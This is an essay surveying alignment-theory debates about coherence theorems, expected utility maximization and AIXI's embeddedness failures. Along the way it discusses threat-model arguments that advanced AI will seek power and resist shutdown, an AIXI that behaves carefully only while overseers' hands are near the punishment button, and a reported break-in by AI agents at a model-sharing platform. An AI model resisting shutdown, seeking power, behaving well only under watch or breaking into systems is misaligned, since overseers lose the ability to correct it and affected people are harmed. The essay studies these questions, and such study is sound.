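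The phrase "for a dumb reason" caused more trouble, because it has an exact meaning only for the agents in the post. One commenter proposed a general definition, under which crossing is dumb if the agent can prove that crossing is bad, and tried to show that Demski's preferred approach would fail too. Demski found a step that treated a provable statement as true, and the commenter withdrew the argument. The definition was harder to refute. Demski objected that it assumes agents should evaluate actions by what they can prove, which was the point in dispute, and said the troll's rule should instead be one that defenders of the particular theory would accept as a sign of bad reasoning.

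Demski had met supporters of the proof-based theory who didn't accept this criticism. They thought it made perfect sense for the agent to believe it controls whether PA is consistent, which would make the problem unfair. Demski called this the crux. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (April 2021), Demski argued that an agent's expectations about what would follow from an action should equal its conditional probabilities, as in EDT, because anyone can offer an agent whose expectations differ a set of bets that guarantees it a loss. Demski still thought that EDT agents do something silly at the bridge.

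## Whether coherence theorems exist

Alignment researchers have used the threat of a guaranteed loss, as in Demski's argument about bets, to support a much bigger claim, that advanced AI systems will behave like expected utility maximizers. They call this a coherence argument, and it usually runs as follows:

1. According to certain coherence theorems, an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless one can represent it as maximizing expected utility.
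2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems won't pursue dominated strategies.
3. So one will be able to represent sufficiently advanced AI systems as maximizing expected utility.

A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. People often conclude that such systems will acquire power and resources and resist being shut down.

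Unlike the disputes over UDT and FDT, where part of the mathematics was missing, this one was about English summaries of theorems that mathematicians had all proved decades earlier. In 2007 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro presented a version of the standard expected utility theorem, which he described as "derived from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms". Yudkowsky later wrote that a large family of coherence theorems all show that if you aren't shooting yourself in the foot in some sense X, you have some coherence property Y. He added that if your behaviour doesn't fit the pattern of expected utility, "you must be visibly shooting yourself in the foot".

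### Whether the conclusion has any content

The first big argument was about step 3. In 2018 the alignment researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that one can represent any agent at all as an expected utility maximizer. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* an action, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact do *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The agent then scores 1 at every step, and anything that behaved differently would score less. So a robot that just twitches is maximizing expected utility, though nobody would call it goal-directed. (A co-author of an earlier paper with the same construction noted that an agent might deviate once to live longer and so collect more, which means the utility should stay at 0 after any deviation. Shah had assumed an agent that runs forever, for which either version works.)

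Shah thought that people probably would build goal-directed AI, but that the reason for expecting this had to come from something other than coherence theorems, such as what developers want. He imagined a deterministic world that the AI can predict perfectly. Probabilities no longer matter there, and almost all that is left of the mathematics is that an agent that chooses A over B and B over C also chooses A over C. Nobody would conclude from this alone that AI will cause human extinction.

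Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, objected that Shah had treated a question about probability as a question about logic. She argued that coherence considerations may leave every behaviour possible and still make some kinds much more likely. She also thought that an agent's behaviour can look coherent while its preferences conflict. In her example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the $5 membership offered. Some utility function ranks that exact sequence above all others. But if the program wants its user to have a good membership and more money, and weighs these inconsistently, it has a reason to change. Grace expected such changes to make agents more goal-directed on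 the whole, because an agent that sometimes works for a thing and sometimes against it wastes effort.

"You're mistaken about the view I'm arguing against," Shah replied. He accepted the argument for agents that already care about something, but denied that an agent must care about something because it is intelligent. Grace then set out what she took to be the whole argument, distinguishing weakly having goals (some drive towards something, at least sometimes) from strongly having them (pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively). On this account, coherence arguments describe a pressure that moves agents from weak goals to strong ones, and Shah doubted the earlier step, from being intelligent to having even weak goals. He said this was basically right, and they agreed that nobody knew how strong the pressure is. Shah also told Grace that the summary she wrote for her research group looked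 good to him. A heading in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* states his point that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directedness.

Rob Bensinger, another reader, suspected that some of the trouble came from the word "imply" in Shah's title, which said that coherence arguments do not "imply" goal-directed behaviour. In ordinary English, "imply" often means that one thing makes another more likely, so Bensinger suggested "entail". LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments* page, which collects posts on the subject, now lists Shah's post with "entail" in the title.

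This didn't resolve Richard Ngo's complaint that nobody could say what it means for a real agent to be an expected utility maximizer. Grace had appealed to preferences inside the agent, but she defined them in terms of behaviour. Ngo compared utility to the health points of a game character, who dies when they reach zero. People can prove theorems about health points, but that doesn't make the concept well defined for humans. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that a theorem assigning consistent health points to patients would be a huge advance for deciding whom to treat first. Ngo agreed, but said that anyone who set out to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would do it badly. He worried that people designing AI were using utility in this way.

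### What the cited theorems cover

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed step 1 instead, in "There are no coherence theorems." He used the term for the kind of theorem step 1 needs, one showing that agents that cannot be represented as expected utility maximizers are liable to pursue dominated strategies. He examined the cited results and concluded that none of them met this definition.

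The best known is the theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. One can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
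- Independence: an agent that strictly prefers X to Y also strictly prefers a chance *p* of X to the same chance of Y, when it would otherwise get Z in both cases.
- Continuity: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of them is worse.

Nothing here is about dominated strategies. Someone who wants to get from this theorem to step 1 needs a separate argument that agents pay a price for breaking each axiom. The other results people cite have different gaps:

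| Result | Starting point | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Savage's theorem | Axioms about preferences, with no probabilities given | The preferences fit expected utility, for some set of probabilities |
| Cox's theorem | Axioms about degrees of belief | The degrees of belief work like probabilities |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent that bets according to its beliefs | It will accept bets that guarantee a loss if and only if its beliefs, or its way of updating them, break the rules of probability |
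| Complete class theorem | Preferences that are already complete and transitive | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities, none of them zero |

Savage's and Cox's theorems don't involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments involve sure losses, but they restrict an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest to being a coherence theorem, since it connects dominated strategies to expected utility. But it doesn't apply to agents with incomplete preferences, so it can't show that such agents will do badly.

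These conditions were already in the field's own reference material. *Coherence theorems* is an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia to which Yudkowsky contributed. It gives completeness as a condition of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and "a quantitative utility function on outcomes" as the starting point of the complete class theorem. It also defines coherence theorems more loosely than Thornley does, as any theorem stating that an agent's beliefs or behaviour must be "consistent in way X, or else penalty Y happens".

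Thornley concentrated on completeness because no utility function can represent an agent without it, and because Johan Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume it. Gustafsson, a philosopher, had argued for all four axioms in a 2022 book. Omohundro had left completeness out, and Thornley thinks this is why Omohundro equated an absence of cycles in an agent's preferences with transitivity.

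### The egg and the album

Completeness can seem to follow automatically from the fact that an agent faced with two options has to pick something. On this reasoning, if it always picks X over Y, it prefers X, and if it sometimes picks X and sometimes Y, it must be indifferent.

An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways, and Thornley distinguishes them by making one option slightly better, or "sweetening" it. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer one of them once it contains $11. But someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with an extra dollar. In that case she has a preferential gap. She doesn't like the egg at least as much as the album, or the album at least as much as the egg, so her preferences are incomplete.

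This also shows why a utility function can't represent her preferences. It would have to give the egg and the album the same number, since she prefers neither. It would also have to give the egg with a dollar a higher number than the egg alone, and therefore higher than the album. But she doesn't prefer the egg with a dollar to the album.

Philosophers have a money-pump argument that she ought to get rid of the gap anyway. A money pump is a series of trades that leaves someone with less than she could have had, and Ruth Chang suggested the following one in 1997. Here A is the egg with a dollar, A− is the egg alone, and B is the album. The woman prefers A to A−, but has a gap between A and B and another between A− and B. She starts with A and can swap it for B. If she does, she can then swap B for A−.

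| What she does | What she ends up with |
|---|---|
| Keeps the egg and the dollar | A |
| Swaps for the album and keeps it | B |
| Swaps for the album, then for the egg | A− |

Neither swap goes against her preferences, so she might make both. She would then have only the egg, though she knew from the start which trades were coming and could have kept the dollar too.

Thornley replies that she *might* do this, but nothing in her preferences forces her to. She can adopt a policy of never choosing an option that she strictly disprefers to one she has already turned down. Once she has given up A for the album, the policy rules out A−, so she keeps the album (B), which she doesn't consider worse than A. Following the policy doesn't go against her preferences, since she never preferred A− to the album.

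He also argued that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences in other cases. He assumed that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows in advance what trades it will face, and can work out what it would do later and plan accordingly. Suppose the agent can take A now or move on to a choice between B and C.

1. The agent moves on only if B or C, or both, is no worse than A.
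2. Suppose the policy rules out B, because B is worse than A. The policy would then conflict with the agent's preferences only if the agent preferred B to C.
3. But if C is worse than B, and B is worse than A, then C is worse than A.
4. In that case both are worse than A, and the agent would not have moved on.

The same proof extends to longer series of choices. An agent that didn't know what trades were coming could still end up with a dominated outcome, but Thornley would blame its ignorance and not its preferences.

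### Yudkowsky's counterexample

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Thornley had confused coherence theorems with representation theorems, and offered money-pump arguments for the missing axioms, transitivity and completeness. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, he would charge them a penny for each swap to an item they prefer, until they had their original item back and were three pennies poorer. If someone can't compare two goods, he would swap the goods in whichever direction helped him complete a money pump, and he didn't expect them to object. With both axioms in place, he wrote, the complete class theorem applies, so "There are no coherence theorems" is false.

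Thornley's policy directly answers the part about swaps, because the agent objects when a swap would leave it with less than it had turned down. He also pointed out that the penny trades rule out only cycles, and having no cycles is a weaker condition than transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C. Its preferences contain no cycle, but they aren't transitive. A commenter proposed a pump for this case. The agent chooses between A and C, and if it takes C, it is sold B for a penny and then A for another, so it ends up with A minus two pennies. But an agent that foresaw these trades would see that the first choice was really between A and A minus two pennies, and would choose A.

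Yudkowsky wasn't satisfied and compared Thornley to someone who points at a rock and says the complete class theorem doesn't apply to it because it has no preferences. He wanted an example of a powerful agent that isn't coherent and still isn't dominated, including the actual choices it makes. Thornley replied that a rock is a poor example of incomplete preferences, since one can represent it as indifferent between everything. In response to the request, he described an agent "as powerful and future-steering as you like" with the preferences in the egg example.

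Another commenter gave the more concrete example of an agent that follows Thornley's policy and prefers one basket of apples and bananas to another only if the first has at least as many of each fruit and more of one. The commenter asked how an expected utility maximizer would ever beat this agent in a world containing both. They also thought such agents were worth studying, because problems like getting an AI to accept correction may have no solution for utility maximizers. Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have answered the question about competition, which was the most important one for his argument.

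A third commenter thought that Thornley had the emphasis backwards, because avoiding dominated strategies is what requires special conditions. An agent needs either the full set of axioms about preferences, or all but one of them plus foresight, advance knowledge of the trades and a special policy. Thornley said he thought this was right. The commenter added that an agent with one gap in its preferences barely differs from an expected utility maximizer. Thornley agreed, but said that an agent can have any number of gaps, and one with many may behave very differently.

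### Shah's money-pump theorem

Shah objected to the definition. To show that theorems of the general kind people had in mind exist, he wrote one out in a comment. Let m(*x*, *y*) be the amount of money an agent would pay to switch from world *x* to world *y*, where *x* and *y* belong to a finite set of possible worlds. A negative amount means the agent would have to be paid to switch.

**Theorem.** Suppose nobody can money-pump the agent, meaning that no series of switches that returns to its starting point has payments totaling more than zero. If m(x, y) > 0 and m(y, z) > 0, then m(z, x) < 0.

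**Proof.** Suppose instead that m(z, x) is zero or more. Then the payments for switching from *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* back to *x* add up to more than zero. This is a money pump, which contradicts the assumption.

For example, an agent that would pay $3 to go from *x* to *y* and $2 to go from *y* to *z* must demand at least $5 to go back to *x*.

The proof takes two lines because the notation does a lot of the work:

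- The function m gives one number for every switch, so the agent always has a definite price. Shah identified this as a hidden form of completeness.
- The price depends only on the two worlds. Shah mentioned that it can't change over time. For the same reason it can't depend on what the agent has already turned down, so no function m describes an agent that follows Thornley's policy. The woman with the album will take the egg for it on some occasions and refuse on others.
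- The worlds don't include the agent's bank balance. Its prices are the same after a thousand trades as before the first.

Shah also expected some readers to reject the ban on money pumps, on the grounds that there may be nobody around to run one.

Thornley agreed that this was a theorem, but it shows only that an agent with cyclic preferences can lose money. It doesn't show that agents must maximize expected utility, so it isn't a coherence theorem in his sense.

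Thornley and Shah also had a smaller misunderstanding about the word "assumption". Thornley had written that theorems, unlike money-pump arguments, need no substantive assumptions. Shah thought this was plainly wrong, because theorems have the form "suppose X, then Y". Thornley answered that "if James is a bachelor, then James is unmarried" is true whether or not James is married, so someone can assert it without assuming anything about James. Both uses of the word are standard. The difference matters here only because step 1, as people usually write it, does not include completeness as a condition.

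### Whether anyone had made a mistake

After this exchange Shah wrote that he now understood. On Thornley's definition, a coherence theorem has to derive a utility function from nothing but the absence of dominated strategies, and Shah agreed that no such theorem exists. He still thought the definition "pretty weird". Thornley agreed that there is a true theorem very close to step 1, which adds the assumption that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

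That left Shah and Thornley little mathematics to argue about, but they still disagreed about whether people in the field had made an error. Shah denied that the authors Thornley quoted had made the one he attributed to them. He argued that people always leave out some conditions when they put a theorem into English, often because the notation already includes them, as in his own example. He thought writers should mention the conditions that readers are likely to doubt, and said he would have been much more sympathetic to a post that asked researchers to highlight completeness. Thornley replied that the authors could have included the condition in a few extra words if they had meant it, and that they would hardly have cited Cox and Savage if they had been thinking of the complete class theorem. Shah said they seemed to agree on the facts, and he was less interested in whether people had been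 making a major error.

Shah is right that nobody should expect an English summary to contain every condition, but this defence fits some of the quotations better than others. It fits Arbital, which stated completeness in its list, but not Omohundro, who said that he was doing without given axioms. It also doesn't fit Yudkowsky's reply to Thornley. Yudkowsky said that he could derive completeness by offering swaps, not that he had assumed it and left it out for brevity. This suggests that he thought step 1 was true as stated.

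Other readers focused more on the label "coherence theorem". One wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is obviously a coherence theorem, and that denying it is like saying Arrow's impossibility theorem isn't about voting because it assumes things about good voting systems. Thornley pointed out that he had explained what he meant by the term in the second sentence of the post. A LessWrong reader preferred Yudkowsky's formula with X and Y, and thought it significant that the formula leaves the meaning of "shooting yourself in the foot" to intuition. Thornley answered that however people fill in X and Y, either no theorem will match or the theorems that match will be too weak to support the argument about AI. A commenter thought this was fine, since the name for a rough category of theorems shouldn't guarantee that arguments built on them work. Thornley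 replied that an argument shouldn't have a premise that is false on one reading and useless on the other.

Thornley's dilemma seems correct as a criticism of the three-step argument. But his title made a claim about coherence theorems in general, and readers who used the term more loosely thought they could refute that claim by naming a coherence theorem. One of these readers suggested that a title like "You don't need to maximise utility to avoid domination" could have avoided much of the confusion.

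### A toy theorem about final states

In 2024 John Wentworth and David Lorell tried to clear up several of these confusions with a theorem simple enough to check by hand. Their theorem describes an agent that moves through a series of states. At each time it chooses its next state from those it can reach, and its choice may depend on the time and its current state. Nothing is random, and only the states at the final time, T, have value.

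One proof shows that some policies can't be optimal for any assignment of values to the final states, except one that gives them all the same value. Its example is an agent that can reach every state from every other but always stays where it is. Staying in a state is optimal only if no other state has a higher value. Since the agent stays in whichever state it starts in, this must be true of every state, so all the values are equal.

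The general proof works backwards from the end. Let V(S, t) be the value of the best final state the agent can reach from state S at time *t*. An optimal policy always moves to a state with the highest V available.

1. Suppose that the agent could move to either P or Q from two different states at the same time, and that it picks P from one and Q from the other. Wentworth and Lorell call this an inconsistent revealed preference.
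2. If the policy is optimal, the choice of P shows that V is at least as high for P as for Q, and the choice of Q shows the reverse. So they are equal.
3. The final state that the agent reaches from P must therefore have the same value as the one it reaches from Q.
4. Equalities like this link up. If they link all the final states together, every final state has the same value.

If they don't, the final states fall into separate groups. The agent's choices never rank these groups in a circle, since a circle would have merged them. One can therefore number the groups in order, and the policy is optimal when those numbers are the values of the final states.

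The theorem involves no traders or adversaries, which was meant to answer the objection that nobody will money-pump you in real life. Wentworth and Lorell also expected it to extend to agents that are only nearly optimal. They mainly argued against the claim that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. That claim is true if utility can also depend on the steps along the way, because the function can then reward whatever the agent does, but it is false if utility depends only on the final states. They think coherence is a nontrivial property when an agent is steering things far in the future.

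They called the theorem a toy because it leaves out uncertainty. The proof would fail if the agent couldn't see its whole state. Because the theorem has no probabilities, it yields values but not *expected* utility, so it can't be the missing theorem in step 1 either.

A commenter objected that the theorem assumes too much, because it starts by asking which values a policy might be maximizing, whereas coherence theorems are supposed to start from preferences and derive a utility function. The commenter had also seen people defend the mild claim that an agent can be represented as a utility maximizer, then slide into the alarming claim that it will relentlessly maximize some resource that humans care about. Wentworth answered the first point by citing an earlier post, in which he had argued that optimizing a part of the world amounts to maximizing a utility function over it. The commenter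 accepted this and said they had misunderstood the scope of the new post, but still thought it was a large leap from an agent that makes long-term plans to one that maximizes a resource without limit.

Steven Byrnes pointed out that the post had left out a condition, and the reply was "Technically correct." If the agent always starts in the same place and no two routes lead to the same state, then every route is the best way to reach its final state because it is the only one, and the theorem rules nothing out.

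Another reader worked through what this means for memory. Suppose a front door and a side door both lead to prize rooms 1 and 2, and the agent goes to room 1 from the front door but to room 2 from the side door. By the theorem, the rooms must be equally good. But if the state also records which door the agent used, "room 1 by the front door" and "room 1 by the side door" are different states, and the agent may value them differently. If the state includes the full history, every route ends in a different state, so the theorem doesn't constrain the agent's choices.

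Thornley's policy runs into the same issue. The agent in the toy theorem has no memory apart from the state, so it can't avoid options worse than those it turned down unless the state records them. If it does, two routes on which the agent turned down different options never lead to the same state. Wentworth and Lorell's result therefore doesn't show that an agent with preferential gaps will do anything wasteful.

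Byrnes thought the case of perfect records was mostly a technicality. One could in principle rewrite a preference for never using one's little finger as an extremely complicated preference about the speeds of air molecules in 2050, but real agents can't observe or control anything so fine. For them, different routes do lead to the same result, as far as anyone can measure.

### How people use the term now

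The terms "coherence theorem" and "representation theorem" don't have settled meanings. Two people writing an introductory article on AI safety disagreed about which term applied to Savage's theorem, and one of them asked on LessWrong. Wentworth replied with the definitions he and Lorell use, without claiming that they were standard. For them, a representation theorem shows that some preferences or behaviour can take a particular form, while coherence is about whether a system's choices in different places, times or circumstances fit together without waste. On this usage, Savage's theorem is clearly a representation theorem and arguably also a coherence theorem. Wentworth didn't want to define coherence by exploitation, because a system can waste resources without anyone profiting. The bacterium *E. coli*, for example, can't sign contracts, and the resources it wastes probably end up as heat.

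The older dispute about goals restarted in 2026, when Yudkowsky commented under Shah's post that it "seems to completely miss how the actual argument works". He argued that if developers reward an AI for later outcomes, training will remove strategies that go in circles, along with any strange preferences for particular histories. He offered this as the reason the Hugging Face hack "went through in practice", referring to the break-in by OpenAI agents that July at a platform for sharing AI models.

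One reply said that someone must show that outcomes are what the AI cares about before they can show that a highly capable AI of that kind will be dangerous. The commenter considered Yudkowsky's point about training a perfectly good argument for the first claim, but said Shah's complaint had been that people left that claim out. The commenter imagined a pretend stock market in a class of teenagers who don't care about ending up with fake money and only want the prices to display funny numbers, such as 69 and 666. That market would be full of easy profits. Someone answered that these players would soon run out of money, leaving the market to those who trade coherently. The commenter replied that, for AI, whether the players care about the money is what's in dispute.

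In the same thread, another participant complained that people keep narrowing "coherence arguments" to something easy to refute. They said the phrase covers a wide range of arguments, including Yudkowsky's about training, and that anyone who wants it to mean less should at least propose a different name for the rest. The first commenter thought people had always used it for the mathematical part alone. LessWrong's page on the term doesn't settle the disagreement, because it has no definition, only the words "This page is a stub" above a list of posts.

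## Whether AIXI can reason about itself as part of the world

The agent in Wentworth and Lorell's toy theorem moves between states of a world but is not part of that world. The same is true of AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. In 2013 and 2014, people at MIRI argued on LessWrong that an AIXI running on a real machine might therefore drop an anvil on its own hardware. AIXI has an exact definition, but the claims about it were informal, and proofs came about a decade later.

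### The equation

AIXI interacts with an environment in turns. On each turn it takes an action *a* and receives a percept *e*, which consists of an observation and a reward *r*. On turn *t* it takes the action given by

argmax_aₜ Σ_eₜ … max_aₘ Σ_eₘ (rₜ + … + rₘ) × ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

- *m* is the last turn AIXI cares about, so rₜ + … + rₘ is all the reward still to come.
- ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) is the weight AIXI gives to receiving those percepts if it takes those actions. It is the sum of 2^−l(p) over every program *p* that outputs the percepts when someone feeds it the actions. Here l(p) is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves its weight. The past is fixed, so programs that got it wrong drop out of the sum.
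- Each Σ adds up the percepts that AIXI might receive on one turn.
- Each max assumes that AIXI will respond to them with the best action available, and argmax picks out the best action now.

Suppose AIXI has one turn left and only two programs fit the past, one 10 bits long and one 12. AIXI weights them 4 to 1, or 80% and 20%. Under the shorter program, the left lever gives a reward of 0.2 and the right lever gives nothing. Under the longer one, the right lever gives a reward of 1 and the left gives nothing. The expected reward is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for the left lever and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for the right, so AIXI pulls the right lever, though it will probably get nothing.

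No agent gets more reward than AIXI on average when simpler environments count for more, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, but other agents can get more in particular environments. No computer can run AIXI, because its definition sums over infinitely many programs and there is no general way to tell which of them will ever produce an output. Hutter also defined AIXItl, a computable version that considers only programs up to length *l* and running time *t*. It is still far too slow to be practical, since there are about 2^l programs to check.

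The dispute is about the max operators in AIXI's equation. The equation averages over what the world might do, but the max operators assume that AIXI will keep choosing the best action. The equation has no term for an event, such as a blow to the head, that makes AIXI choose differently. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses AIXI as the model of an agent that stands outside its world, and contrasts it with Emmy, an agent made of the same pieces as everything around her.

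### An anvil, a trade and a thermometer

The wiki page *Anvil Problem* quotes Yudkowsky's claim that AIXI and AIXItl would sooner or later "drop an anvil on their own heads" out of curiosity. His reason was that they can't conceive of an outside event changing how their computation works.

In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) defended the claim in a dialogue with Xia, an imaginary supporter of AIXI. Xia points out that AIXI can learn about its hardware in great detail, for example from a scanner that reads its transistors one at a time. Bensinger answers that AIXI would still expect its future actions to follow from its present memories, whatever happened to the chips that store them. In the comments, Bensinger wrote that AIXI can consider "every physical hypothesis, but not every indexical hypothesis". An indexical hypothesis is about which part of the world is you.

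Xia's most practical suggestion is to train AIXI with small injuries. Its trainers could hold a magnet near a fuse and let AIXI observe its right arm slowing down, or lower its reward a little as it starts to lift the anvil. Bensinger replied that AIXI would learn to avoid only the dangers its trainers recognize. It might also suspect a huge reward at the bottom of a cliff and accept a few small punishments near the edge to reach it (the same reasoning as with the right lever). And it would notice that punishments come when human hands are near a button, so it might try the cliff again once the hands were gone.

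Xia also proposes adding programs that halt, so that AIXI could predict its own death. Bensinger objected that a program needs extra code to halt, so there would always be a shorter one that fits the past equally well and keeps going. Cole Wyeth commented years later that this isn't quite right, because standard AIXI already considers histories that stop. Some programs run forever but stop producing output, so AIXI's probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. The shortfall is the probability that no percept comes.

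In *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, Nate Soares describes games in which the problem makes an agent lose something definite. In one, a robot called Rob can trade cargo worth $1 for cargo worth $100. Omega, the other robot, agrees only if the first eight registers of Rob's memory show that Rob is committed to the trade. A short program written for this game gets the $100 cargo. If Rob runs AIXItl, it never does, however long it trains, because AIXItl controls Rob's movements but can't rewrite the registers that hold its own code.

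A commenter blamed the wiring between AIXItl and the robot, arguing that no program could do well in a robot that was unable to move right, and that nobody would call this a flaw in the program. Soares answered that one could connect AIXItl's output to its own code, but after the first turn the robot might no longer be running AIXItl, so the theorems about AIXItl would no longer apply. I think both are right. The game shows that AIXItl's guarantee of doing as well as any program of its size fails once the program is a physical object that others can inspect, but not that AIXItl reasons badly about what it can control.

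Wiring matters less in the game described in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares 2015). An agent can take one prize from a box, or do a long calculation that opens the box and lets it take all ten. A thermometer destroys everything if the agent gets too hot. AIXItl runs a vast number of programs before every action, so it may overheat even if it tries to take only one prize.

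### What "AIXI would destroy itself" could mean

Bensinger's readers could imagine an AIXI that learned to be careful. One described an agent that runs on machines in several cities and shares data between them. Each time a machine is destroyed, the agent can no longer see or act in that city. The reader asked why it would then be reckless about losing its last machine. Another replied that the agent might learn that it loses sight of a city without learning that its goals will suffer. The first reader answered that if losing machines really didn't hurt its goals, even an agent that understood its own nature would have no reason to protect the machines.

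Bensinger had also argued that some better design must be possible, since humans don't drop anvils on their own heads. Cyan, one of the most persistent critics, replied that their own children would have done so without parents watching. Bensinger agreed that training data matters, and said the criticism of AIXI would be very wrong if AIXI started without a concept of death but eventually arrived at one.

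That was a clear statement of what would count against the claim, but the claim itself was still unclear in several ways:

- Which agent? AIXI can't exist in a computable world, so any real machine would run an approximation, and approximations have problems of their own. Soares points out that AIXItl takes more than *t* steps per turn, so any world that contains it does too. AIXItl therefore gives zero probability to every world that contains it. It may still find a good approximation to such a world, as Soares accepted in the earlier thread.
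- Which programming language? The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, and the equation leaves that machine open. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that a bad choice can make AIXI behave very badly, so "AIXI would do this" is incomplete until someone names the machine.
- What happens after the anvil lands? As one of Bensinger's readers noted, the formal specification doesn't say. AIXI's choice depends on whether the programs it favours predict a black screen with no reward, an end to all percepts, or another ordinary day in the lab.
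- How strong is the claim? It could mean that AIXI has no way to represent itself as a physical object, that it would never learn to avoid damage, or that it would actually drop the anvil.

The last ambiguity caused most of the disagreement in the comments on *Failures of an embodied AIXI*. Cyan objected to the claim that AIXI's method of learning can't discover certain facts about its body. Soares replied, "I make no such claim here." Cyan then quoted an earlier post, in which Soares had written that such an agent couldn't understand that heat might cause errors in its memory. Soares stood by that statement. He explained that AIXItl might notice that its memory chips mirror its reasoning, but wouldn't pay a penny to protect them from a cosmic ray, because it would assume that the reasoning would continue regardless.

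Another participant pointed out that AIXI's hypotheses include worlds that stop responding to its actions after a certain moment and respond to some other program instead. Such a hypothesis has much the same effect as "I have been damaged". But to be useful, it has to become likely before the first serious accident, and theory gives little assurance that it will. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take. It can't learn much from experience about something it can do only once.

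Cyan conceded after working through an example. However well a program simulates AIXI's circuits, the equation supplies each action from outside, so the simulated circuits never determine it. If a laser cut the simulated AIXI in half, its output wire would still carry whatever action the equation chose. But after rereading an introduction to AIXI, Cyan wondered whether everyone had misread it. Perhaps each program simulates the whole agent, including its output wire, and AIXI discards the cases where its action doesn't match. Hutter's definition supports the first reading, since the programs take the actions as input. The second reading describes a different agent, and nobody had worked out how it would behave. One participant advised MIRI to submit its arguments to a journal or conference, expecting referees to settle the matter.

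### Joint AIXI

Eleven years after Bensinger's dialogue, Wyeth and Hutter's *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) analysed an agent much like the one in Cyan's second reading. They call it joint AIXI. Its hypotheses generate the whole history of actions and percepts, so the same rules have to explain both. This is the most direct way to put AIXI's actions inside the world. Wyeth and Hutter note that people had usually assumed joint AIXI would fail, often without distinguishing it from the original AIXI.

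Joint AIXI predicts a percept by conditioning the universal distribution over whole histories on everything so far, including the action it has just taken, so its own actions change what it believes. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely, and one gave a 90% chance that the agent would now go left while the other gave 10%. After going left, joint AIXI assigns them probabilities of 90% and 10%, whereas AIXI keeps both at 50%. This is the difference between the two readings of C(a, o) in Newcomb's problem, and Wyeth and Hutter describe joint AIXI as following a kind of evidential decision theory.

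They then tested it on about the simplest world there is. The agent chooses 0 or 1, and its reward is the same number.

1. For AIXI, "copy the action" is a short program with a fixed weight, and it predicts every percept correctly. The probability AIXI gives to the whole run of percepts therefore never falls below some positive number, whatever the actions are.
2. A hypothesis for joint AIXI has to account for the actions as well. "Each action is a coin toss, and each percept copies it" loses half its weight with every action, so hypotheses that account for the actions better can overtake it.
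3. For some sequence of actions, joint AIXI's probability for the correct next percept keeps falling below a fixed level less than 1. Even if that level were 0.9, fifty such turns would bring the probability of the whole run down to about 0.5%. In the long run it goes to zero.

So joint AIXI can fail to learn even a very simple rule. Wyeth and Hutter then proved that if its probabilities are rescaled at every step to add up to 1, the agent learns to predict any deterministic world, whatever actions it takes. They doubt that this result extends to worlds that involve chance, but the question is open.

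Together, the two results show that joint AIXI's mistake in the copying world, without rescaling, is to keep giving a noticeable probability to there being no next percept, rather than to expect the wrong one. Rescaling removes only the probability that the history stops, and that is enough to make the predictions correct. The forum critics had worried about an agent that could never expect its experience to end, which is almost the opposite of the failure that Wyeth and Hutter proved.

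The result also depends on the strong assumption that an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter assumed this because joint AIXI's choices are harder to compute than any of its hypotheses. Its actions therefore come from a process it can't model exactly, and they found it hard to guarantee anything about those actions. But the bad sequence of actions is uncomputable, and a joint AIXI that chose its own actions might never produce it. They say they don't know whether joint AIXI would behave well in reasonable environments.

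Their abstract says that they attempt to formalize the "commonly asserted failures" of AIXI and prove that they occur, but they don't prove the anvil claim. Their theorem is about joint AIXI's predictions, not self-destruction, and the original AIXI learns the copying world easily. The proofs answer only one of the four questions that arguments run together, a question about validity, and only for one variant in the worst case. It was already clear from AIXI's definition that it can't represent itself as the thing making its choices. Whether it would learn to avoid anvils is still a matter of judgement and depends on the choice of machine, the training and the approximation. Wyeth reported in a comment on Bensinger's post that Hutter didn't expect the problem to matter in practice. An agent with a camera sees its own hand holding the pen, and so builds a model of nearly all its hardware without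 any special provision for a self.

### Versions built to be part of the world

Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, which MIRI researchers built in 2015 because they presumed that joint AIXI would fail. It uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. When a definite answer would contradict itself, the oracle may answer at random. With the oracle, the agent is no harder to compute than the worlds it considers, so it can be part of one of them and doesn't need to treat its own actions as an adversary's. Later work showed that a computer can approximate one such oracle ever more closely. The serious limitation is that reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how it would evaluate a chance to improve itself.

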